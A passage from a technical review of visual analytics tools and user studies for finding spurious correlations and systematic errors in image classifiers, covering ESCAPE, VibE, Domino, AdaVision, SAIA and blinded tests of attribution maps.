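The tool clusters images that look alike and have a similar ΔC. Once the analyst has collected a few clusters, it suggests similar ones and counterfactual ones, which look similar but have a ΔC in the opposite direction. In one example, a user collected people with glasses and found that CLIP rated them as more like CEOs. The counterfactual cluster contained women with glasses, whom CLIP rated as less like CEOs, so the pattern the user had first found was specific to men with glasses. An analyst who sees only confirming examples would probably miss this.

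Slyman and colleagues warn against using the tool to argue that a bias is absent. If CLIP fails to recognise some kinds of meal as meals, for instance, the tool won't show those images, so the analyst can't find out whether CLIP classifies them as healthy.

*VibE* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Apple that works with any image model because it needs only the model's inputs, outputs and error scores. The tool clusters images by their CLIP embeddings and uses GPT-4o to summarise each cluster. GPT-4o also proposes ten concepts that distinguish the ten worst results in a cluster from the ten best, based on their captions. The analyst can then search the whole dataset for a concept and compare the average error of the matching images with that of other groups, with 95% confidence intervals.

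Six engineers tried VibE on three models. One engineer investigated an object detector's worst cluster, 109 images mostly of fruit on sale. GPT-4o generated the summary "fruit in market", and a search for that phrase returned 77 of the 109 images. These 77 accounted for most of the poor results, and the other 32 did not differ significantly from the whole dataset. The engineer had to open the images to discover that the labels were inconsistent, with some annotators drawing a box around each banana and others around the whole bunch.

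A cluster's statistics can look convincing even when its images provide weak evidence. In one cluster from a model that reconstructs faces, the summary described people with headscarves and glasses, but most of the photographs showed the same woman speaking at different events. Repeated pictures of one person are not independent evidence about headscarves, even if the confidence interval is narrow. The engineer searched the rest of the dataset for headscarves and hats and found that the error was higher for those images too.

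Yuan and colleagues include this statistical comparison to discourage engineers from acting on a coincidence. The comparison helps, but the search covers the same dataset that suggested the idea, so the data that produced a chance pattern can also count as partial evidence for it. CLIP also handles some searches badly, such as "not wearing hat" or "two bananas".

### What the analyst still has to notice

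The tools take over different parts of the search:

| Tool | What the software supplies | What the analyst has to notice or judge |
|---|---|---|
| ESCAPE | Errors beside correct predictions, and scores for concepts | The recurring feature |
| AttributionScanner | Slices of images with similar influential features | Whether the model should be using that feature |
| VISLIX | Slices of similar failures, with written explanations | Whether the explanation is right, and what the clustering missed |
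| VLSlice | Clusters that the added word moves up or down | Which feature the images share |
| VibE | Clusters, suggested causes and a comparison of averages | Whether a suggested cause is real |

ESCAPE depends most on what a person notices. If nobody notices the grass and defines a concept for it, the tool can't score that concept unless its automatic detection happens to find grass. Ahn and colleagues tested this step separately in a controlled experiment.

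Users of AttributionScanner need knowledge of the subject more than skill at observation. Anyone can tell that a mouth shouldn't determine hair colour, but an engineer inspecting a chest X-ray model may not know whether a bright patch on the lung is a sign of disease or an irrelevant device, and would need a doctor to label the slices.

The main job of an analyst using VISLIX or VibE is to question the tool's fluently worded suggestions. Five of the six engineers who used VibE formed hypotheses from its summaries. The sixth found the summaries helpful but preferred to inspect the images directly for accuracy. Suggestions save time only when they are right, because an analyst given a wrong one still needs to look at the images about as carefully as if there had been no suggestion.

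These two tools may be better at revealing missing associations, such as when a classifier mistakes black cats for dogs. The classifier's own embeddings may scatter those cats among the dogs, but a general-purpose model such as BLIP-2 or CLIP can still group them because it learned about black cats from other data. The slice of cars with open bonnets in VISLIX is probably an example of a missing association, since such cars were unusual in the data.

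### What the demonstrations can show

The demonstrations show that these tools can display a spurious association and that an expert can use the visualization to form a hypothesis about it. They provide much less evidence of how often an analyst would succeed, because nobody in these sessions tried to find the same faults without the tool.

When researchers plant faults in the data, as with ESCAPE's cats and dogs, they know the right answer and can check whether people find it. But planted faults tend to be simple and strong, and experts may already know the fault in a famous dataset such as Waterbirds. The sessions with VISLIX and VibE used errors that nobody had planted, which is closer to real work. However, researchers have no complete list of those errors, so they cannot tell which ones the experts missed.

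Yan and colleagues adapted VISLIX to classifiers and ran both it and AttributionScanner on the same Waterbirds task. They examined the slices where accuracy was below 70%, seven from AttributionScanner and five from VISLIX. Six of AttributionScanner's slices involved water backgrounds and one involved land, with various species mixed together. VISLIX instead separated particular birds, such as gadwalls and mallards that the model classified as landbirds, and kingfishers near water that it classified as waterbirds. It also found a group of towhees, which are landbirds, that the dataset wrongly labelled as waterbirds. The two sets of slices barely overlapped, so an analyst using only one of the tools would have had an incomplete account of the model's failures.

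More recent methods automate the search further, without an interactive display. *UNBOX* (2026) finds misleading cues from a classifier's output probabilities alone, which suits models whose inner workings are secret. *CB-SLICE* (2026) finds failing slices and attaches keywords to explain them, but it works only on models designed to predict named concepts before they predict a class. Both were tested on Waterbirds. *GH-ESD* (2025) covers detectors and similar models. It generates hypotheses about the errors, uses a vision-language model to tie each one to regions of the images, and then tests them statistically. The paper also presents a new benchmark, on the grounds that artificial associations like those in Waterbirds don't capture the complexity of real failures.

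## Controlled studies of whether people find the right errors

To learn whether a tool helps people find errors, researchers need a second group that does the same task without the tool and a way to tell correct answers from merely plausible ones, but few studies have both.

### ESCAPE against a simpler tool

Ahn and colleagues ran such an experiment with 22 people recruited through a university mailing list. All had some experience of machine learning or statistics, and 13 were doctoral students. Eleven used ESCAPE, which shows errors beside correct predictions and scores concepts that the user defines. The other eleven had a confusion matrix and a list of images, each with its true class, its predicted class and the model's confidence. Both groups inspected the skewed cat-and-dog classifier from the expert demonstration, which had five planted associations.

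Sessions lasted an hour, including a 15-minute introduction. Participants had to find the associations themselves, with no ready-made concepts on the screen.

| Planted association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cages with cats | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass with dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| People with dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink objects with cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
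| Jeans or sky-blue objects with dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The average ESCAPE user found 2.0 of the five associations, and the average user of the simpler tool found 0.7. Ahn and colleagues report no significance tests for these counts, but Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.03 for cages, 0.02 for grass and 0.67 for people. With five comparisons, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.01, so neither the cage result nor the grass result is conclusive alone. Still, both differences are large and favor ESCAPE.

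Common-sense guessing probably doesn't explain ESCAPE's advantage. Participants did sometimes reason from common sense, for example that cats are likely to be indoors or in a cage, and someone could guess that a model links grass with dogs without looking at any photographs. But users of the simpler tool could have made the same guess, and only one of them named grass.

Almost nobody found the two associations with coloured objects. Ahn and colleagues suggest that these patterns were less noticeable because they were the most weakly planted of the five. ESCAPE could score the colours as a concept only after somebody had noticed them.

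Ahn and colleagues report that participants had a precision of 0.75 (the share of the associations they named that were right) and a recall of 0.39 (the share of the planted associations they found). The recall figure probably covers only the ESCAPE users, because it nearly matches their 22 successes out of a possible 55, or 0.40. Users of the simpler tool had 8 out of 55, or 0.15.

The precision figure is harder to interpret. Participants considered 26 concepts, including triangular ears and small animals, and the model may have learned some of these even though nobody planted them. Even a classifier that Ahn and colleagues trained on the unaltered photographs associated grass with dogs and cages with cats. A list of planted faults therefore doesn't cover everything a model has learned, and some answers counted as wrong may have been right.

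The simpler tool was a weak baseline because it had no map and no way to retrieve similar images. Eight of its eleven users compared errors with correct predictions by hand, which ESCAPE does automatically. A plain gallery showing the two side by side might have produced much of the same benefit, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that comparison from the effects of the map and the concept scores.

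Ahn and colleagues say they used this baseline because the interactive tools from related studies were either unavailable or needed extra data. No participant used DASH or ConceptExtract, so the experiment doesn't test the paper's claim that earlier visual analytics tools failed to help with systematic errors.

### Checking hypotheses about errors that nobody planted

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) had no planted faults to compare participants' hypotheses with, so they checked each hypothesis against more images.

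The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and studied its failures to detect aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices, four for each kind of object. For comparison, they made another 20 "slices" by picking misclassified images at random.

Fifteen computer-science students looked at 12 slices each, without knowing how the researchers had produced them. For each slice, the student saw 20 images with the errors outlined in red, wrote a hypothesis about what kind of image the model fails on, and ticked the images that fitted it. Three students saw each of the 60 slices, which gave 180 hypotheses.

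One hypothesis was that the model does badly on broccoli on pizza. To check such a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test images of broccoli by how well they fitted the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 images that best fitted "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching images. The model detected 88% of the typical broccoli, so its accuracy on broccoli on pizza had to be 68% or less for the hypothesis to count as correct.

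The researchers excluded 44 hypotheses because they couldn't find 15 matching images for each, which left 136 (the counts in their appendix add up to 138). They searched the same test set that the slices came from, so some of the images that led to a hypothesis could also count towards confirming it.

### How Domino and PlaneSpot find slices

Both algorithms look for groups of images that resemble each other and on which the model makes similar mistakes. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, starts with CLIP embeddings. It assumes that every image belongs to one of a fixed number of hidden groups, and that each group has its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. It then adjusts the groups to make the observed data as probable as possible, by maximising

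$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S=j)\; P(z_i \mid S=j)\; P(y_i \mid S=j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S=j)^{\gamma}$$

where *zᵢ* is the embedding of image *i*, *yᵢ* is its true label, *ŷᵢ* is the model's prediction and *S* = *j* means that the image belongs to group *j*. If γ were zero, the algorithm would group images by appearance alone. A larger γ makes it favour groups whose images share the same kind of mistake, even if they look less alike. Johnson and colleagues set γ to 10.

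In the invented example of cats and dogs, the 30 cats on grass that the model misclassified as dogs have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction, so Domino would tend to group them together. In the study, Domino returned the groups whose labels and predictions differed most.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot. It reduces the inspected model's embeddings to two dimensions with scvis, a method related to t-SNE. It then adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight. PlaneSpot clusters the images on these three numbers and ranks each cluster by its error rate times its number of errors, which favours large problems. A cluster of 100 images with 40 errors scores 0.4 × 40 = 16, while a cluster of ten images that are all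 errors scores 10.

PlaneSpot clusters points on a map very similar to the one an analyst sees in a tool such as ESCAPE, including the distortions from flattening the data, whereas Domino works in 128 dimensions, which no analyst could view.

### How often the students were right

By the main measure, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Students were right 35% of the time when shown random errors, 49% when shown PlaneSpot's slices and 73% when shown Domino's. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Four of the researchers had also designed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

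The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers measured accuracy, and they tried two alternatives:

| How the researchers checked a hypothesis | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images against typical images of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Matching images against all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Matching images from a more selective search, against all images of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% |

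CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views highest, and these are easy for the model. The model detected 88% of the broccoli in the 100 most typical images but only 58% of all broccoli. Using all images of the object for comparison, instead of only the typical ones, lowers the baseline, so fewer hypotheses pass. The selective search ranks images by how much better they fit the full description than the object's name alone. In a small trial, it returned more matching images, but they were harder.

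Domino came first and random errors last by every measure, and this order held when the researchers required a gap of 10 or 40 points instead of 20. The overall success rate is much less certain, because it was 51%, 37% or 68% depending on how it was measured. The p-values also somewhat understate the uncertainty, because the significance tests treat the hypotheses as independent even though each student wrote twelve and three students described each slice.

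Even when participants saw randomly chosen errors, they formed a correct hypothesis about a third of the time, probably because some causes of failure, such as small or partly hidden objects, are common enough to appear in any sample. A sophisticated tool should therefore be judged by how much it improves on random selection.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Designers of these algorithms often judge a slice by its coherence, meaning whether one description fits most of its images. Both algorithms did well by that standard. Students ticked about 13 of the 20 images as fitting their description, compared with 9 for random errors, and they found the slices easier to describe than random errors.

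But the number of fitting images barely correlated (0.06) with whether a hypothesis was correct. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. The study had fewer than 90 such hypotheses, so a weak relationship is possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

Plumb and colleagues use an example to explain how this happens. If a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people, it gets 20 out of 200 such photographs wrong. An algorithm designed to collect errors may return exactly those 20. A student who sees a gallery of zebras with people, all outlined in red, concludes that the model can't handle zebras with people. That description fits every image in the gallery, but it is wrong because the model recognised the zebras in the other 180 photographs, which the student never saw.

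A slice can also be too narrow. If the model fails on all zebras but the algorithm returns only those photographed with people, the analyst may conclude that the people cause the errors. She would then collect more photographs of zebras with people and leave most of the problem unfixed.

Both mistakes are easy to catch by looking at images outside the slice, as the analyst in the invented session did when she opened the correctly classified cats. Several students asked for something similar, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people test a hypothesis immediately, and suggest showing people images that contradict it. Most existing tools retrieve images that resemble the supporting ones, which makes a wrong hypothesis look better supported.

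People also drew different conclusions from the same pictures. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and all three disagreed for 30%. This count is generous, because a pair of descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they meant the same thing. At least one annotator accepted 48 of the 120 pairs, but both accepted only 26.

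The disagreement is a problem for any tool that relies on a person to interpret a gallery, because the result depends on who is looking. But a team could also make use of it by collecting several hypotheses about a slice and checking them all, which would take little effort if the tool made checking quick.

The students saw a fixed grid of 20 images and couldn't filter, search or open a map. The study tests how well people read a gallery, a step that nearly every tool in this field relies on, but not how much interaction would help them. The students also had no special knowledge of the subject, although recognising a giraffe rarely requires any.

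### AnchorViz and the comparison with sampling

The simplest automated alternative to an analyst is a rule for choosing which examples to check. *AnchorViz* (Chen, Suh and colleagues, 2018) compared such rules with people using an interactive map of web pages.

In AnchorViz, the user drags a few pages to the edge of a circle to make an "anchor", such as one for restaurant menus. Every other page takes a position inside the circle according to how similar its words are to those of each anchor:

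$$\text{position}(i) = \sum_k \frac{s_k(i)}{\sum_j s_j(i)}\, V_k$$

where *sₖ*(*i*) is the similarity of page *i* to anchor *k*, and *Vₖ* is the position of that anchor. Suppose a recipe anchor is at (−1, 0) and a menu anchor is at (1, 0). A page with similarities of 0.6 to recipes and 0.2 to menus appears at (−0.5, 0). If the classifier says that a page is about home cooking but it lies beside the restaurant menus, the user has a reason to open it.

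A page with similarities of only 0.06 and 0.02 would appear at the same point, because the formula uses proportions. A page near an anchor therefore resembles that anchor more than the others, but may not resemble any of them much.

Chen and colleagues planned to compare people using AnchorViz with people checking pages chosen by a sampling rule. They dropped the plan after four pilot participants because the tool took too long to learn. The other 16 participants each used AnchorViz for 20 minutes on a classifier meant to recognise pages about cooking. The researchers had removed most of the classifier's features to create gaps in what it could recognise.

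Participants found an average of 40.9 errors, with a standard deviation of 19.6. The classifier was wrong about 943 of the 3,691 unlabelled pages, or 25.5%. Someone opening pages at random would need to read about 160 of them to find 41 errors, which means reading one page every seven and a half seconds to finish in the same time. The participants were probably faster than that. But some errors came in batches of nearly identical pages, so 41 errors could represent far fewer separate problems.

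The study mainly compared how often participants and sampling rules found errors that remain even after the page is added to the training data with the right label. These errors persist because the classifier has no feature that captures what matters about the page. They made up 8.7% of the pages chosen by uncertainty sampling, which picks the pages the classifier is least sure about, compared with 24% of all unlabelled pages. Fifteen of the 16 participants found them at a higher rate than any sampling rule did.

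However, the comparison favours the participants over the sampling rules. Chen and colleagues had told participants to label pages where they disagreed with the classifier, so they could open a page and skip it if the prediction was right, whereas every page a rule selected counted, whether or not the classifier was right. A person who read random pages and kept only the classifier's mistakes would also have scored far above the rules.

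When the researchers added the chosen pages to the training data, each of the 16 participants' selections improved accuracy on separate pages more than uncertainty sampling did. Only three participants' selections beat random sampling, although the errors participants found may have been more unusual than those in the random pages.

In AnchorViz, also, an average of only about 13% of the classifier's errors stood out as conflicting with the anchors around them. Participants explained some of the errors, for instance by noting that "squash" is both a food and a sport, but nobody tested the explanations.

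### What automated slice discovery finds

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 tasks, each with a dataset, a model and a slice on which the model was known to fail. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also described slices in the photograph datasets by choosing from thousands of phrases, and its first choice was the correct name or a synonym in about 35% of cases.

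The 36% looks similar to the recall of 0.39 among ESCAPE's users. Ahn and colleagues mention the limits of automated methods when they discuss their result, and conclude that people are precise but miss a lot. We can't tell from these figures whether people or algorithms find more, because the tasks were completely different. ESCAPE's users had to name five associations in one small dataset, while Domino was tested on picking out the right images across many datasets, and it failed on some slices because they were rare or badly labelled.

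Domino's mixture model performed less well when a slice failed because of a correlation, the case closest to a spurious association. A much simpler method, which sorted the images into the cells of the confusion matrix, did better. In the invented session, most of the cats that the model called dogs were on grass, so they were already grouped in one cell. Clicking that cell and looking carefully at its images is therefore a strong starting point for an analyst.

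Plumb and colleagues tested the algorithms on models with several planted faults. They generated images of simple shapes and mislabeled certain kinds during training, so they knew every group on which the model would fail. PlaneSpot found 88% of these groups and Domino 64%. In a similar test with COCO photographs, the rates fell to 48% and 38%, even with a looser definition of success. Both algorithms did worse when a model had more faults, and generally when the failing group was narrower.

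PlaneSpot beat Domino in both of these tests, yet students who saw Domino's slices were right more often. The difference between the students' results narrowly missed statistical significance by the main measure, and the tests used different faults, so this isn't a clear reversal. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the algorithm with the best benchmark score will be the most useful to an analyst.

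A person might also see groups that an algorithm overlooks. Plumb and colleagues mapped several large datasets and found that some known failures formed tiny clusters or odd shapes, which a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to find. They suggested that a person could mark these groups on the map, and noted that nobody had systematically compared this with automated clustering.

### People with a search tool against Domino

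*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct comparison. It presents AdaVision, a tool that searches a collection of five billion images instead of relying on a fixed test set. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching images. The user then marks a few predictions as right or wrong, and the next search favours images that resemble the failures. A language model, GPT-3, suggests further descriptions to try.

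In the main experiment, 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field each used two versions of the tool, for 15 to 20 minutes per version. The reduced version could still search by text and run the model, but it didn't learn from earlier failures or suggest descriptions. This is a better control than ESCAPE's because it isolates the features being tested. People found nearly twice as many failures with the full version. Twelve of the 40 found at least two separate faults when using the full version, compared with only one when using the reduced version.

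Some of these faults were spurious associations. One strong image classifier linked kitchen worktops with microwaves and witches' hats with cauldrons, and it predicted microwaves and cauldrons in photographs that didn't contain them.

Gao and colleagues then compared descriptions from AdaVision sessions with descriptions that Domino had generated automatically. Each method supplied five descriptions for each of six kinds of object, such as bananas and brooms. The researchers retrieved 50 new images for every usable description and counted how often two classifiers failed:

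| Source of the description | Failure rate, stronger classifier | Failure rate, weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Just the name of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two ways of writing captions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 25.5% and 20.4% |
| People using AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The table leaves out Domino's unusable captions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which made up 62% of the captions from one captioning method and 33% from the other. Other captions made sense but missed the cause of the errors. For example, the stronger classifier failed on only 10% of new images that fitted "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

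People had several advantages, though. They could search billions of images, while Domino had only the few errors that strong classifiers make on a standard test set. The new images came from the same collection that the AdaVision users had searched, excluding any they had already seen. Gao and colleagues also chose the five AdaVision descriptions with the most failures for each object, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six objects. The result shows that a person with a good search tool can beat a 2022 algorithm with a small test set, but not that people are better at recognising what a group of errors has in common.

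Johnson's study suggests that the captions caused much of Domino's trouble. When students described Domino's slices themselves, most of their hypotheses were confirmed. The two studies used different images and different standards, so this comparison is loose, but it is consistent with having software group the errors and a person describe them.

### Language models that propose and test hypotheses

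Newer systems also automate the description. VISLIX uses language models to draft explanations for an expert to judge, and other systems also test their own explanations. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, a system that works roughly as a careful analyst would.

SAIA takes an image model and a target, such as "suit". It looks at the images the model scores highest and proposes a feature the model may rely on. It then tests the idea by generating or editing images, for example by changing a suit's colour, and records how the score changes.

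SAIA tests each conclusion on two new sets of generated images. Both sets contain the target, but only one contains the suspected feature. If the model's scores for the two sets are too similar, SAIA revises its hypothesis and tests again, for up to ten rounds. In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. In the new images, the model gave its highest scores to bears with a child playing with them, so SAIA narrowed the hypothesis.

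This procedure avoids the problem with the zebras because SAIA has to predict which new images will score high and which low. A description that merely fits a collection of errors would fail that test. The images are synthetic, however, so a model may respond to them differently than to photographs.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted dependency, including colour, background and the gender of the person in the picture. They built each model from an object detector and a second detector that lowers the score when a chosen feature is absent. SAIA did significantly better than versions that didn't check their own conclusions. In unaltered models, it found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that a detector used for driving relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, so a version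 built on a current model would probably do better.

*GH-ESD* describes a statistical check for a similar purpose. A vision-language model can wrongly label a feature as present, which would make a false hypothesis look well supported. The method therefore tests whether errors become steadily more likely as images fit the hypothesis more strongly. For instance, if snow causes a detector to miss stop signs, the detector should miss more of them as more snow covers the signs.

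No published study appears to compare people using an interactive tool with one of these newer systems at finding faults in the same model, given the same data and time. Researchers could run one using the benchmark introduced with *GH-ESD*, in which experts have grouped real failures of several object detectors and a segmentation model and located them in the images. They could give the detectors to both analysts and automated systems, then check every hypothesis on new photographs, as Johnson and colleagues did with their students.

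## Blinded tests with spurious signals that users were not told about

People who tested ESCAPE and AdaVision knew that their job was to find faults, but an engineer deciding whether to release a model may have no reason to suspect one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the images. They asked whether an explanation of the model's predictions would alert her.

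### How the researchers planted the signals

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images, and tied the signal to a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the "pre-puberty" class.

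A model may ignore a signal that researchers plant, so they checked each model by adding the signal to clean images:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+s) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the predicted class of a clean image *x*, *x* + *s* is the same image with the signal added, and *j* is the class tied to the signal. Suppose a model assigns 200 clean X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag changes 180 of those predictions to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious. Normal models had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Unlike a count of tags in the training data, this score directly measures how often the signal changes the predictions.

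### Three ways to score an explanation

Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from both kinds of model, testing four kinds of attribution map, TCAV's concept scores, and a method that ranks training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. For the maps, they used a standard index of visual similarity, *S*, on which identical images score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

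$$\text{Known signal} = S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x+s),\, G\big)$$

$$\text{Cause for concern} = S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x),\, E_{\text{norm}}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{False alarm} = S\big(E_{\text{norm}}(x+s),\, E_{\text{spu}}(x+s)\big)$$

*E* is the map for a spurious or a normal model, and *G* is an ideal map that highlights only the signal.

The known-signal measure applies when an engineer already suspects the tag and inspects an X-ray that has one. A high score means the map highlights the tag, as it should. The cause-for-concern measure applies when she suspects nothing and looks at ordinary X-rays. A high score here is bad because it means the flawed model's maps look like a normal model's, so nothing will alert her. A high false-alarm score is also bad because it means a tagged X-ray produces similar maps whether or not the model relies on the tag.

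These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays. The last row compares the normal model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map for the flawed model.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
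| Normal model against the ideal map (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlight the tag fairly well when it is present. Guided Backprop does best but has the worst scores in the other rows. Earlier research found that methods of this type depend little on what a network's later layers have learned, which would explain why Guided Backprop's maps look similar for both models.

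Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. That is a strong conclusion, since three of the four scores indicate only weak similarity on their own scale. The two models' maps of clean X-rays differ, but two normal models trained from different random starting points would also produce somewhat different maps, so the difference may have nothing to do with the tag. An engineer with only one model couldn't make this comparison anyway.

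The blur was much harder to detect. Even on images with a blurred background, the known-signal scores for the hand X-rays were only 0.13 to 0.21. An engineer who suspected the blur and chose images that contained it would still have learned little from the maps.

### Maps that highlight the tag in every model

The false alarms also weaken the case for using attribution maps to confirm a suspicion. In the dog photographs, the gradient map of a normal model matched the ideal map better (0.76) than did the gradient map of the model that relied on the tag (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in both maps would have wrongly concluded that the normal model relied on it too.

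In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this problem more directly by training classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. A third had no watermarks. The models trained on the first set had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

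Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, the marked area received about twice the average importance, whichever set the model had trained on. The watermark's presence in the photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether it had been a useful clue or an irrelevant mark during training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which involves no model.

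This casts doubt on a well-known success from 2019, when researchers used an attribution map to conclude that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier may well have done so, but Clark and colleagues show that the map would probably have highlighted the watermark regardless. To confirm reliance, an engineer should remove the mark or paste it onto other images and see whether the predictions change, which is what the spurious score measures.

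### Concept scores and influential training images

TCAV produced fewer false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores distinguished the flawed models from the normal ones, but the scores did not reveal the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints that a radiologist would inspect, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of model, so a flawed model's score for "wrist" does not show that the model also responds to a tag.

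ACE finds concepts automatically, but its method of cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested. It failed for the stripes and for the blur, which spreads across the background and has no obvious piece to cut out. ESCAPE also builds concepts from segments and probably shares this weakness.

An engineer could find the flaw with the ranking of training images only if she chose a tagged X-ray and noticed that many of the most influential training images had tags too. A common summary of such rankings, the share of top images that belong to the correct class, improved in the flawed models, so someone who relied on it would have trusted those models more.

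### Would people release the model?

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers, because similarity scores don't measure what a person would conclude. They randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

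| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the flawed model without a warning about the spurious signal. When users were warned, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV was effective, and only when users knew about the signal.

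In the table, unwarned people who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model a point lower than the normal one, so the explanations may have caused some doubt. The warned TCAV group showed the same one-point difference but rated both models lower, so the warning may have made people more cautious in general without helping them tell a flawed model from a sound one. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

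A deployment rating also reflects both what people noticed and what they were willing to accept. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in pilot studies for a different experiment, people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some participants who gave the flawed dog classifier a 3 may have noticed the signal and thought it unimportant.

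### Confirming a suspicion and forming one

Adebayo and colleagues advise an engineer who suspects the tag to inspect images that contain it and to compute the explanation for the class associated with it. With TCAV, they advise her to test the tag as a concept against that class. She can take these steps only if she has already thought of the tag.

The same applies to the concepts analysts define in ESCAPE. The experts who used AttributionScanner on Waterbirds already knew about the background bias, so their session resembles the condition in which users were warned about the spurious signal.

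An ordinary test set may give the analyst little reason to suspect a tag, because a tag that appears only on pre-puberty X-rays helps the model classify them correctly. The errors begin when another hospital puts a similar tag on everyone's X-rays, and an interactive tool would then be more useful. If the new data included 40 tagged X-rays of older teenagers and the model classified nearly all of them as pre-puberty, those errors would fall in one cell of the confusion matrix. Anyone who clicked that cell would see a gallery of tagged X-rays.

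Participants in the 2022 study saw static displays and could not explore slices, retrieve similar images or compare errors with correct predictions. The study therefore tests explanations that visual analytics tools often include, but not the tools themselves. Many participants were also unlike the intended users, as 52 had no familiarity with the subject, while 30 were machine-learning researchers and 21 were practitioners. The results are a good reason to doubt that a layperson will discover a shortcut from a few maps, but they are weaker evidence about whether a developer with an hour, an interactive tool and relevant data would find one.

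### When people have to identify the signal

Sixt and colleagues measured more directly what people had learned about a model. They created pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also made the animals' colour and block shape vary with the class, and trained a model that used both. Participants judged whether each of five attributes, including the background, was relevant to the model.

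The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to one of three displays and kept 192 responses after excluding those that showed serious misunderstandings. One display was a plain grid of 50 images, sorted by how confidently the model had assigned them to each animal. Another showed automatically discovered concepts as highlighted regions. The third showed counterfactuals, images that change gradually until the model's prediction flips.

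| Correct judgments | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
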